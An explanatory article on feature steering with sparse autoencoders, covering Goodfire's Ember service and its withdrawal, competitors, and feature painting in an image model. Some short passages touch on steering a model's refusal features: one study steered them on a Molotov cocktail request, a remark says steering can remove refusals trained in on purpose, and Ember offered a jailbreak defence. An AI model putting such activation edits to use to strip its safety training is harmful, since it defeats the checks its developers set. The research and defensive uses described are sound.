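# Feature steering sold as product customization, and the worry about safety-washing

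## What is feature steering, and how does it differ from prompting and fine-tuning?

Feature steering changes an AI model's behaviour while the model runs, by raising or lowering internal signals that correspond to recognisable concepts. It grew out of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A language model such as Claude or Llama contains billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. Steering changes the intermediate results that the model computes from its weights, but not the weights themselves.

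Safety motivated much of the early work on feature steering. Researchers hoped to find the internal signals for things like deception or dangerous code and turn them down. From 2024, interpretability companies, especially Goodfire, also offered the technique to customers as a way to set a model's tone, persona and style. Using it for both purposes raises the worry about safety-washing, which means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety and getting credit for it when it contributes little or nothing.

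### Activations and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, usually thousands of them, called an activation, and the next layer works from that list. Steering mostly acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Researchers found that concepts usually match combinations of numbers in the list rather than single numbers. In a lay version from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. The list can also be pictured as a point in space. Suppose a model's activations have three numbers, which average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on texts about cats. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and an activation that lies close to the arrow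 suggests the text is about cats. A feature is a direction like this that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper that brought the method to a commercial-scale model, sets out the two hypotheses behind this picture. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. The researchers found the theory useful and fairly convincing, but acknowledged that it had not been tested much. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, steering along one also pushes slightly along its neighbours.

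### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for separating thousands of overlapping concepts that share one list of numbers is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This second, smaller network has two halves and learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

The encoder takes the activation h and gives every feature i in the dictionary a value:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

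It multiplies h by learned weights w_i, adds a learned constant b_i, and replaces any negative result with zero (this last step is the ReLU). The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

ĥ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + f_m·d_m

Each d_i is the direction of one feature, which can be scaled to length one. Training rewards the SAE for making ĥ close to h and penalises it for the total size of the feature values. The penalty makes most values zero for any given token. Otherwise, the network could use a bit of every feature to describe everything, and no feature would mean much. *LangFIR* (2026) describes both this penalty and an alternative, which is to keep only the K largest values.

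Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never activated over a test sample of ten million tokens. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full inventory, even for the one layer they studied. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, customers have no setting to adjust for it.

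### How features get their names

The features an SAE learns are numbered directions without names. There are millions of them, too many for people to label by hand, so another language model does it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, describes a typical pipeline. For each feature, the company collected passages that activated it, both weakly and strongly, asked Claude what they had in common, and used the answer as the label.

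Goodfire then scored the labels by giving a model each label with two passages, one that activated the feature and one that did not, and counting how often the model picked the one that did. A harder version used one true example and three distractors to test whether the label could distinguish the feature from others with similar descriptions. Other groups ask a second model to predict the feature's activations from the label, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does.

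These scores measure whether a label describes the text that activates a feature, but a person steering the model needs to know what it will do when the feature is turned up. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that a label can be right about when a feature activates and still fail to predict the effect of steering it. They chose features without using labels. They asked Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model for a Molotov cocktail manual, listed the features that were active during its refusal (fewer than 100), and then turned candidates up to see which ones produced more refusals. This method works for finding features that affect one behaviour, but it would not label a whole catalogue of features.

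Goodfire reported a related weakness in its own pipeline. Many of the most influential features activate on punctuation or on the special markers in a chat transcript, and Claude tended to label them as being about punctuation. The problem persists. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) is about labels that describe when a feature activates rather than what it causes. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates the explanation from the feature's decoder direction, which is what steering uses.

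### Adding and clamping

There are two basic operations. The simpler is to add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

h' = h + a·d

Here a is the steering strength. A positive a pushes towards the concept and a negative a pushes away from it. The other operation is clamping, which fixes the feature at a chosen value:

h' = h + (c − f)·d

where f is the feature's present value and c is the value wanted. Adding gives the same push whatever the model is doing at that moment. Clamping gives a large push when the feature is far from c and none when it is already there.

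The clamping formula follows from the decoder. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature's value in the reconstruction from f to c, and added the error back unchanged. Every other term cancels, so the net change is (c − f)·d. They made this edit at every token, and the model ran its remaining layers on the result, h'.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the feature's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Take the feature's value to be the plain reading of h along d:

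2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Adding with a strength of 3 adds 3·d = (1.8, 2.4) to the original activation, which gives (3.8, 3.4) and a reading of 5 along d. Clamping to 0 instead adds (0 − 2)·d = (−1.2, −1.6) to the original activation, which gives (0.8, −0.6) and a reading of 0.

Now suppose the model also uses the direction (1, 0) for an unrelated concept. Its reading starts at 2, then becomes 3.8 after the addition or 0.8 after the clamp, though nobody adjusted that concept directly. This is one way to cause an off-target effect, a change in behaviour that the user did not ask for. This two-dimensional example greatly exaggerates the overlap. In a space of thousands of dimensions, any two directions can be nearly perpendicular, but there are also millions of features to disturb.

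The example simplifies the encoder to a plain dot product with d. A real encoder has its own weights, which need not match the decoder's direction, and it also adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The f in the clamping formula comes from this encoder, so running the encoder again on h' would not necessarily return exactly c.

The right steering strength has to be found by trial and error. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest value a feature had reached on their dataset, and mostly tried values between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the range seen in ordinary text to get interesting results. They guessed that this was because related features normally activate together, so a feature steered alone has to be set unusually high. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Goodfire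 was more cautious and limited each feature in its Llama 3 interface to between plus and minus its observed maximum.

Raw strengths also don't carry over from one model to another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the average length of the activation was about 1,577 in a Qwen model and 35 in a Llama model, so a strength of 10 is substantial in the Llama model but negligible in the Qwen model. The experiments therefore covered strengths up to 1,000 in the Qwen model and up to 10 in the Llama model.

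One can also compute a direction without an SAE, by averaging the activations on texts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Templeton and colleagues tried this with one or two examples per concept, on seven concepts they chose because feature steering had already worked on them. The simpler method did about as well on two and failed to steer usefully on the other five. The researchers acknowledged that with more examples it might match or beat theirs. In their view, the main advantage of features is that an SAE finds concepts nobody had thought to look for. The steering step itself has stayed the same, and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, still adds a scaled decoder direction to the residual stream.

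### Golden Gate Claude

Most people who have heard of feature steering heard of it through Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activated on mentions and pictures of the bridge, and clamping it to ten times its maximum activation made the model begin to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version on its public site for 24 hours in May 2024, the same week it published the research.

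Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* page gives examples of the model's behaviour. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*).

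Golden Gate Claude was strong evidence that features affect a model's behaviour. The researchers had named the feature from the texts that activated it, and turning it up produced behaviour that matched the name. Anthropic called the edit precise and surgical, which is fair as a description of where it intervened. But the resulting assistant brought up the bridge in almost every conversation, and Anthropic warned users that its behaviour might be jarring. It was far from a setting that a business could leave on in a product.

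### Prompts, weights and activations

Anthropic explained that Golden Gate Claude's behavior did not come from a system prompt or fine-tuning, the two usual ways to customize a model. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit, sorts customization methods by where they intervene. Prompting counts as an input control because it works on the text going in. Fine-tuning, which alters the weights, is a structural control, and feature steering, which alters the activations, is a state control. A fourth group, output controls, covers methods that step in as the model produces its answer.

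A system prompt is text that the developer attaches to every conversation, such as an instruction to be brief, be formal or speak as a pirate. Writing one takes no technical skill, and changing it takes seconds. It adds a little processing to each request, and the model may follow it loosely. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire's November 2024 sales case for steering, argues that developers spend hours on a prompt, soon hit diminishing returns, and break something old with each new fix. It also argues that prompts are all-or-nothing, whereas a feature has a continuous range, and shows average response length changing as the conciseness feature is turned up. This argument has some merit, although a prompt can also request a specific length, such as eighty words.

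Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Someone has to assemble the examples, pay for the computation and check that the model learned what was intended rather than an accidental pattern in the data. The result is in effect a new model. Cheaper variants train only a small add-on. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports that one such add-on takes up around 50 megabytes and a steering vector under 10 kilobytes. A developer can therefore store many vectors and apply or remove them case by case. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering needs no additional passes through the model, though steering too strongly can make the output less fluent.

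Goodfire called feature steering "zero data, no-code fine-tuning". That may be true for the customer adjusting the features, but somebody must first train an SAE on a great many activations and label the features it finds, which takes money and time. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature from Sonnet with existing methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

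Steering also adds no new knowledge, and Goodfire told customers to fine-tune a model if they wanted to add new information. Turning up a feature for insurance law would make a model talk more about insurance law, using what it had already learned. It could not supply the terms of a policy the model had never seen, but a developer could include those terms in a prompt.

In an early comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ranked prompting first and fine-tuning second, ahead of feature steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that this comparison underrated SAEs.

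The biggest practical difference is access. Steering requires reading and overwriting a model's activations partway through its computation, which *HyperSteer* (2025) lists as a limitation that prompting does not share. Customers of a closed model can only send and receive text, so they cannot steer it themselves. Steering is available to the company that owns the model, people who run a model with public weights, and customers of a supplier that hosts such a model and offers steering controls. Goodfire worked with Meta's Llama models, which have public weights, and released SAEs for two of them (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). According to Goodfire's model card, the SAE for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has 121 features active on average.

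An SAE fits one layer of one model. When a better model comes out, a developer can try the old prompt on it right away, but the old SAE is useless, and someone has to train another and label its features. Goodfire had noticed in conversations with customers that teams preferred prompting and moving quickly to newer models over putting resources into fine-tuning. It took this as an argument for steering, but the same preference could equally count against steering, since customers have to wait for the supplier each time they change models.

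## What has been sold as feature steering, and what became of it?

Goodfire began selling feature steering through an online service called Ember in December 2024 and marked it as deprecated in February 2026. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion that same month, but by then it was promoting other work, mainly shaping models during training and extracting scientific findings from them.

### The first promises

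Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting startup, and McGrath had started the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The business plan was based on an argument about safety. According to Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm, Ho wrote on the forum LessWrong in December 2023 that for-profit companies could grow much faster than nonprofits. He thought startups that worked on short-term safety problems would later be well placed to work on long-term ones.

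In August 2024 Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. In its press release, it promised developers precise controls over a model's output and compared using them to performing "brain surgery" on the model. It pitched the tools to businesses as a way to make models more reliable, citing a McKinsey survey in which 44 percent of business leaders had seen at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour. It also said the tools could reduce retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Goodfire described itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and it expected the same tools to serve both this aim and its business customers.

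A research preview built on Llama 3 followed that autumn. Researchers were among the first sizeable groups to use it. In November 2024, more than 200 of them in 15 countries used Goodfire's API at a hackathon to detect adversarial attacks, remove hazardous behaviour and prototype safety features.

### The advertised uses

The November 2024 post in which Ho argued for steering over prompting also listed possible uses for customers, beginning with the continuous scale for conciseness. Goodfire then described a business with ten customer segments, each needing a different mix of brevity and technical detail. The business could keep one model and change the feature settings for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts.

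That would save less work than it seems to, because someone still has to choose ten combinations of settings and check that each gives acceptable answers. Numbers are easier to vary than paragraphs, especially if a business wants every combination of three levels of brevity and three levels of detail, but a developer can also write one prompt with two blanks and fill them in for each customer.

Goodfire also imagined giving end users controls, such as sliders for how a chatbot communicates with them. Someone generating a picture could increase the number of balloons by 20 percent or remove the dogs from one part of it, and someone generating music could reduce the trumpets and raise the classical feature by 30 percent. Goodfire claimed in the post that prompting alone could achieve none of this, which is too strong, since people often ask chatbots for shorter or friendlier answers. The percentages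 are also misleading, because a 20 percent increase in steering strength might add no balloons or increase their number by far more than 20 percent.

According to the post's section on deep customization, an engineer could do in minutes what would have taken months of fine-tuning. The examples were creating characters, giving a customer service agent a company's brand voice, and getting a model to engage in ways it previously would not. The last example could mean something as harmless as playing a villain in a story, or it could mean dropping a refusal that the developer had trained into the model on purpose.

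The most elaborate example was a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when it detects that the customer is angry. The system reads the value of an anger feature while the model processes the customer's message, and if the value is high enough, it turns up features that make the model more generous. This is a clever use of the technology but an odd business policy, because customers would soon learn to act angry to get a bigger discount.

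Goodfire's main demonstration from the research preview was "Conscious Llama", a version of Llama with several features adjusted at once. It discussed questions of consciousness at length, which the unsteered model would not do. Like Golden Gate Claude, it demonstrated persona control, and it is not evidence about whether Llama is conscious.

The post named no customer for any of these uses. Its evidence was the chart of response lengths and a screenshot of Conscious Llama.

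### How Ember worked

Ember let customers steer a large model without running it themselves. Goodfire hosted two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE attached to each. A customer's software sent text and a list of feature settings, and got back the steered response. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a third-party profile from October 2026, the service accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so developers could try it without rewriting much code.

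The hard part for a customer was deciding which of the many thousands of features to change. Contrary Research describes three ways of doing this:

- **Auto Steer** took a short description of the desired behaviour and returned a set of features with strengths already chosen.
- **Feature search** let the customer look through the catalogue and find features similar to one they already had.
- **Contrastive search** took two sets of example chats, one showing the behaviour to encourage and the other the behaviour to avoid. It found the features that best told the two sets apart, then reordered them using a written description of the goal.

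Contrastive search made customers less dependent on the automatic labels because it started from examples. They still had to test what the chosen features did.

Ember's sample applications mostly read features without changing any. One switched to a detailed programming prompt when a feature for code requests activated. Another paused the model when a Coca-Cola feature crossed a threshold, fetched information about a brand partnership, added it to the prompt and let the model continue. A third sorted tweets by sarcasm. Goodfire also reported 75 percent accuracy for a financial news classifier that used only three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

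One sample that did steer the model was meant to make it forget celebrities. It set features for celebrity names and relationship histories to negative values, after which the model described Brad Pitt as "a very interesting character" and left out his biography. Another was meant to defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. Ember would detect the pattern of a jailbreak and turn up the model's refusal feature. Goodfire called this one of the uses it was most excited about, and said it worked without affecting performance, speed or cost.

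The launch announcement named three partners: Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company; Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which probes AI systems for failures. According to Contrary Research, these early partners gained higher scores on safety benchmarks, faster audits for personal data and new scientific insights. None of these benefits involves tone, persona or brand voice, which took up much of the November post.

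In May 2025 Goodfire extended the Ember name to pictures with Paint With Ember, a tool for placing concepts on a canvas.

### What it cost, and who used it

Customers paid by the token for both the text they sent and the text they received. During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* page listed $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model. By August 2025 the prices had roughly doubled, to $0.35 and $1.90.

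Goodfire also limited each organization to 50,000 tokens a minute across the whole service. At the public price, a customer on standard terms could have spent at most about $137 a day, or just under $50,000 a year, by running the larger model at that limit around the clock (72 million tokens a day). Hardly anyone runs a service that way, so real bills must have been much smaller. Goodfire would have needed a great many ordinary customers to earn much from its public price list, though it may have had private contracts worth far more.

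The published claims about usage are hard to interpret. Contrary Research reported in 2025 that the number of tokens Ember processed was nearly tripling every month, but it gave no starting number, and usage can easily triple when a service has few users. It attributed the growth to hundreds of researchers doing basic interpretability research, which isn't evidence that businesses wanted to customize their chatbots this way. Contrary Research also said that Ember supported internal evaluations at several frontier AI developers, but it didn't name them or give a revenue figure.

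Rakuten is the customer whose use is best documented. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, described it in early 2026 on *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Rakuten used Goodfire's technology to check all its users' queries each day for personal information, so that it would not pass private data to outside companies. The system had to handle English and Japanese and mark the exact tokens to remove. Rakuten could not train it on real customers' data, so the developers trained it on invented examples and then tested it on real ones. An SAE-based approach worked well here, which Deng attributed to the noisy training data.

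This system is in production, but it reads activations and does not change them. Deng said Goodfire was at a very early stage of exploring training and customization with Rakuten and others.

### Bigger rounds, different customers

Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025, at a valuation of $200 million, according to Contrary Research. Menlo Ventures led the round. Anthropic took part, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, provided a supporting statement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* cites a report by The Information that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup.

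Ember was still the flagship product then, and part of the money was for developing it. But the only customer quoted in the announcement, which SVDaily carried, was Patrick Hsu, a scientist who co-founded the Arc Institute. He said Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire later announced other scientific work, including a materials science partnership with Radical AI in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September.

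Interpretability is easier to sell to scientists than to businesses in at least one respect, because it faces little competition from prompting. A business can get a friendlier chatbot by asking for one in a prompt, but a biologist can't simply ask a DNA model what it has learned.

B Capital led the next round, which raised $150 million on 5 February 2026 at more than six times the previous valuation. Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, did not mention Ember and described the company's product as a "model design environment" with two main uses. One was using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns, which Goodfire called intentional design, and monitoring the model once it is in use. The other was scientific discovery, and Goodfire's example was a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease that it had found by studying a model built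 by the startup Prima Mente.

Goodfire had also changed how it sold its products. Anyone had been able to sign up for Ember and pay by the token, but now the company said it engaged "deeply and selectively" and was looking for a few design partners building high-stakes or frontier systems.

### The withdrawal

Goodfire's notice about Ember, dated February 2026, is one line at the top of its old post on feature steering: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." "Deprecated" usually means that a company has stopped supporting a product and advises people not to rely on it, though the product may keep running for a while before the company switches it off. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice.

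The closest thing to an explanation for the shutdown comes from the Latent Space interview. Asked how Goodfire chooses its research projects, Deng said that the company had tried steering with its first API and found that it "still fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning", so the team started over. This is a remarkable admission from a head of product, because the company had advertised steering as what to use when prompting and fine-tuning fell short. However, she was not talking about the shutdown, so her answer should not be taken as the official reason for it.

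Other reasons are possible. Ember's models were ageing, and each replacement would have needed a new SAE. Hosting large models for customers who pay very little is also a worse business than serving a few large contracts. Goodfire's research was also shifting from SAEs towards the geometric structure of a model's activations, as founders Balsam and McGrath explained in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Deng's remark makes it likely that disappointing performance played some part, but we can only guess how large a part.

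Goodfire continued to research steering. In the same Latent Space interview, Mark Bissell of Goodfire's technical staff steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it looked for a bug in some code. When he turned up feature 43205, the model began describing the code in Gen Z slang within seconds, but it kept working and could still use its tools. Bissell called the demo hacky and fragile. He also mentioned features for conciseness and for the choice of programming language, which seem more useful.

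Deng imagined adapting a model almost instantly into an expert legal reasoner, but said it was not yet clear what the product would be. She said the company wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but that this would take much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in learning algorithms.

A developer who can run Llama can still use the technique without Goodfire, because Balsam and colleagues released the SAEs behind Ember in January 2025. The hosting and search tools, which had made steering practical for ordinary customers, are no longer available.

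### What Goodfire sells now

Ember's successor, Silico, was released on 30 April 2026. Researchers and engineers can use it to look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026). Silico is a different kind of product from Ember because it adjusts the model's weights, which steering does not change.

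Silico is also for different customers, organizations that are training or fine-tuning their own models, including models for biology and robotics. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, lists an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model, a "health check" for problems such as undertraining, and tools for finding out whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on an accident of the data. Readers can request access through the page. The analyst firm Verdantix lists a downloadable macOS version for individual researchers, an enterprise version that runs on a company's own infrastructure, and some consulting. The title of The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a later interview with Balsam, mentions a research agent at $1,000 a month.

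API Evangelist describes the change as a consolidation of Goodfire's interpretability work into Silico. That is accurate for the research, but Silico's product page lists no sliders for adjusting a finished chatbot, so someone who had used Ember to give a shop's chatbot a warmer voice would find little of use there.

Monitoring has continued as a separate line of business. In October 2026 Goodfire began offering it through Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for other businesses. The research has moved further into training. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that on 5 November Goodfire presented a method that uses signals from inside a model to reward it for reaching an answer in the right way. So far the company has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

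### Other sellers and free tools

Goodfire had competitors, though most of them were small and several soon specialized. Contrary Research describes three that offered some form of steering.

Tilde, founded in 2024 with $8 million from Khosla Ventures, released Sieve one week before Ember. Sieve was a complete pipeline for using SAEs to control a model's behaviour in detail. By 2025 Tilde had turned to infrastructure for making interpretability models cheaper to train, so it too had moved away from selling control over a model's output.

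Reticular, also from 2024, works on models that predict protein structure. It used steering to change how exposed parts of a protein are to the surrounding solvent, while keeping the input sequence the same. This is steering in the full sense, but its users are biologists and it doesn't involve tone.

Wisent, founded in 2025, came closest to Goodfire's original offer. It sells a lightweight "brain-editor" API that reads and rewrites a model's activations. It computes its directions in minutes from small sets of contrasting examples, instead of training a large SAE. By August 2025 it had raised at most £500,000, far less than Goodfire.

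Guide Labs instead built a language model designed to be steerable from the start, without having to fit an SAE to it afterwards.

Anthropic, whose research made feature steering famous, never turned it into a regular product. In 2024, after Golden Gate Claude, it gave a limited number of outsiders experimental access to steering. Anthropic was in the best position to sell the technique, since it owned the model, had the SAEs and had just received a lot of free publicity. The lack of a product doesn't prove that steering couldn't succeed commercially, because the company may have had more profitable things to do.

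Many of the other steering tools are free. Neuronpedia is a public website where people can browse features and try steering with them. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its open Gemma models, and IBM gives away the AI Steerability 360 toolkit. These are good tools for research and for technically skilled developers. They also limited what a supplier could charge for steering alone, so Goodfire had to make money from hosting, convenience and support.

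### Personality settings in chatbots

Millions of people now have something like the sliders that Goodfire imagined in 2024. ChatGPT, for example, lets users choose from a menu of preset personalities. Customers evidently want to adjust a model's tone without writing prompts.

Users can't tell from the menu how the setting works. The simplest way to build such a setting is to add a hidden sentence or two to the system prompt when the user picks an option. A company can also train its model to follow these instructions more closely. It could use feature steering, but offering a personality setting is not evidence that it does.

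The use of activations is better documented for monitoring than for steering. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. Like Rakuten's filter for personal data, these probes read the model's activations without changing its personality.

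## How does painting an image with features work?

Paint With Ember, which Goodfire released in May 2025, replaced an image model's prompt box with a blank canvas and a palette of concepts. Users chose a concept, such as a pyramid, and brushed it onto part of the canvas, and the model drew it there. In the conference talk *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) painted a pyramid into a corner, added a wave, dragged the pyramid around, then erased it and put a lion's face in its place. He painted "opening mouth" onto the lion and raised that concept's strength until the lion seemed to roar.

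Painting with features uses the same technique as steering a language model, but an image model's activations correspond to positions in the picture, so a user can steer one part of the picture at a time. Goodfire also grouped thousands of features into a handful of concepts so that people could use them without searching the full list.

### The image model

The tool ran on SDXL-Turbo, an image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters and public weights. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise until a picture is left. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes the three main parts of such models: a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, a network called a U-Net that removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. Older Stable Diffusion models typically take tens of steps to make a good picture,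 but SDXL-Turbo needs only one to four. A painting tool needs this speed because the model has to redraw the picture after every edit.

Goodfire worked on down.2.1, one of the eleven U-Net blocks that use the prompt. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested what the blocks do by switching them off one at a time. Without down.2.1, the framing changed, along with the sizes and orientations of objects. A later block, up.0.1, seemed to add most of the colour and texture. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), an independent study of an older model, also found that the rough composition forms very early, before the first denoising update.

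At down.2.1, the picture is a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch is like a token in a language model and has its own activation, a list of 1,280 numbers. The patches exchange information, so changing one can affect the rest of the picture.

### The features

Goodfire's launch post, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, describes the SAE behind the tool. The SAE has 10,240 features, eight times the number of values in the activation (an expansion factor of 8). It is a BatchTopK SAE with k = 10, which means it keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch of patches. A patch has ten active features on average, but a complicated patch can have more and a plain one fewer. Goodfire tried expansion factors from 4 to 16 and values of k from 10 to 48, and these settings gave the best results.

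Goodfire labelled the Llama features from passages that activated them. For each image feature, it instead gave SDXL-Turbo an empty prompt, turned the feature up and looked at the resulting picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a label from three such pictures. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page for Surkov and colleagues' research, points out that Goodfire took this preview technique from them. The technique suits a painting tool because the label describes what the feature does when someone turns it up.

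Some features were specific, including ones for Munch's "The Scream", the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office, though Goodfire had expected only general features this early in the network. For pictures of particular people, the model did use generic face features at down.2.1, and later layers added the details that made each person recognisable.

Other features stood for actions. When Goodfire painted a "squaring up to fight" feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. A feature for putting hands on the face in distress made a monkey put its paws on its face and gave a Minecraft character block-shaped arms.

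### Grouping features into factors

Single features are too fine-grained for most of what people want to do with a picture. Hundreds of them are active across an image, and dozens may make up one dog. Someone who wanted to move the dog to the left would have to find all its features and move each one.

Goodfire grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), an idea it took from a 2018 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, who had used it to group neurons. NMF approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

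X ≈ W·H

X has a row for each patch and a column for each feature, and its entries are the feature values from the SAE. W has a row for each patch and a column for each group, which Goodfire called a factor, and its entries show how strongly each factor is present in each patch. H has a row for each factor and a column for each feature, and its entries show how much each feature contributes to each factor. The algorithm looks for the W and H whose product is closest to X, with no negative entries in either. Factors therefore can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them correspond to parts of the picture.

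Suppose a picture of a dog among roses has only four patches and three features: fur, snout and petals. NMF finds two factors, with these rows in H:

- dog = (2, 1, 0)
- roses = (0, 0, 3)

The table shows W on the left and the resulting feature values, X, on the right.

| Patch | Dog (W) | Roses (W) | Fur (X) | Snout (X) | Petals (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
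| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The bottom left patch, for example, contains one unit of each factor: 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 3) = (2, 1, 3). The factors reproduce this toy picture exactly, but they don't capture everything in a real picture.

For a real image, X has about 2.6 million entries, most of them zero. Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually gave the most natural set of things to paint with. With three factors, one example image split into parts that a language model labelled "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". The tool computed new factors for each picture, while the SAE's features stay the same.

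The strengths in W have no fixed unit, so a strength of 2 means nothing by itself. If you double every number in the dog column of W and halve every number in the dog row of H, X stays the same.

### What each edit did

Every edit on the canvas changed either W or H. In the toy picture, starting from the original table each time, the edits work like this:

| User's action | Change | New feature values |
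|---|---|---|
| Paint dog on the top right at strength 2 | Set that patch's dog entry in W to 2 | Top right (4, 2, 3) |
| Drag the dog from top left to top right | Move the 2 from one row of W to the other | Top left (0, 0, 0), top right (4, 2, 3) |
| Erase the dog from the bottom left | Set that patch's dog entry in W to 0 | Bottom left (0, 0, 3) |
| Halve the dog's strength everywhere | Multiply the dog column of W by 0.5 | Top left (2, 1, 0), bottom left (1, 0.5, 3) |
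| Take the snout out of the dog concept | Change the dog row of H to (2, 0, 0) | Top left (4, 0, 0), bottom left (2, 0, 3) |

The first three edits affect only the patches the user touches. The last two affect every patch that contains the dog and no others. Multiplying W by H gives the new feature values, which the SAE's decoder can turn back into activations. SDXL-Turbo then uses these to finish the picture. Goodfire found that this worked well even with only the painted canvas and no prompt.

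Bissell showed the last kind of edit by opening up the lion-face concept. As he turned down its strongest feature, a lion's face, and turned up a more rat-like one, the picture changed smoothly from a lion towards a rat. He then subtracted the mane and adjusted some other features, which made the lion look more like a tiger.

### Where the control ran out

Early versions let users combine the canvas with any prompt, but the two could conflict and interacted in unintuitive ways. Goodfire therefore limited the prompt to style in the public version. Style was the obvious choice because the painted layer mostly determines composition. The company thought that SAEs on later layers could eventually control style too.

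Painting a cat's head also required grouping features into factors, because no single feature represented the whole head. The SAE had learned separate features for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces, the fur around the face and so on. Painting with the full "cat head" factor produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced a malformed creature.

Some features encoded position instead of content. One was active only in the four corners of a picture and another along the top edge. Their preview pictures and labels were often misleading, because a picture can't easily show the idea of a corner. They also disrupted the grouping by producing factors that were just stripes along the border, so Goodfire removed them before running NMF.

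Another problem is that paint in one place can change the picture somewhere else. Surkov and colleagues measured this with their own SAEs for SDXL-Turbo, turning single features up and down. For down.2.1, the area where the feature was inactive changed 76 to 82 percent as much as the area where it was active. For up.0.1, the colour and texture block, the figure was only 21 to 35 percent. (The caption of the results table gives the two areas in the opposite order from the one the paper's text implies. These figures follow the text.)

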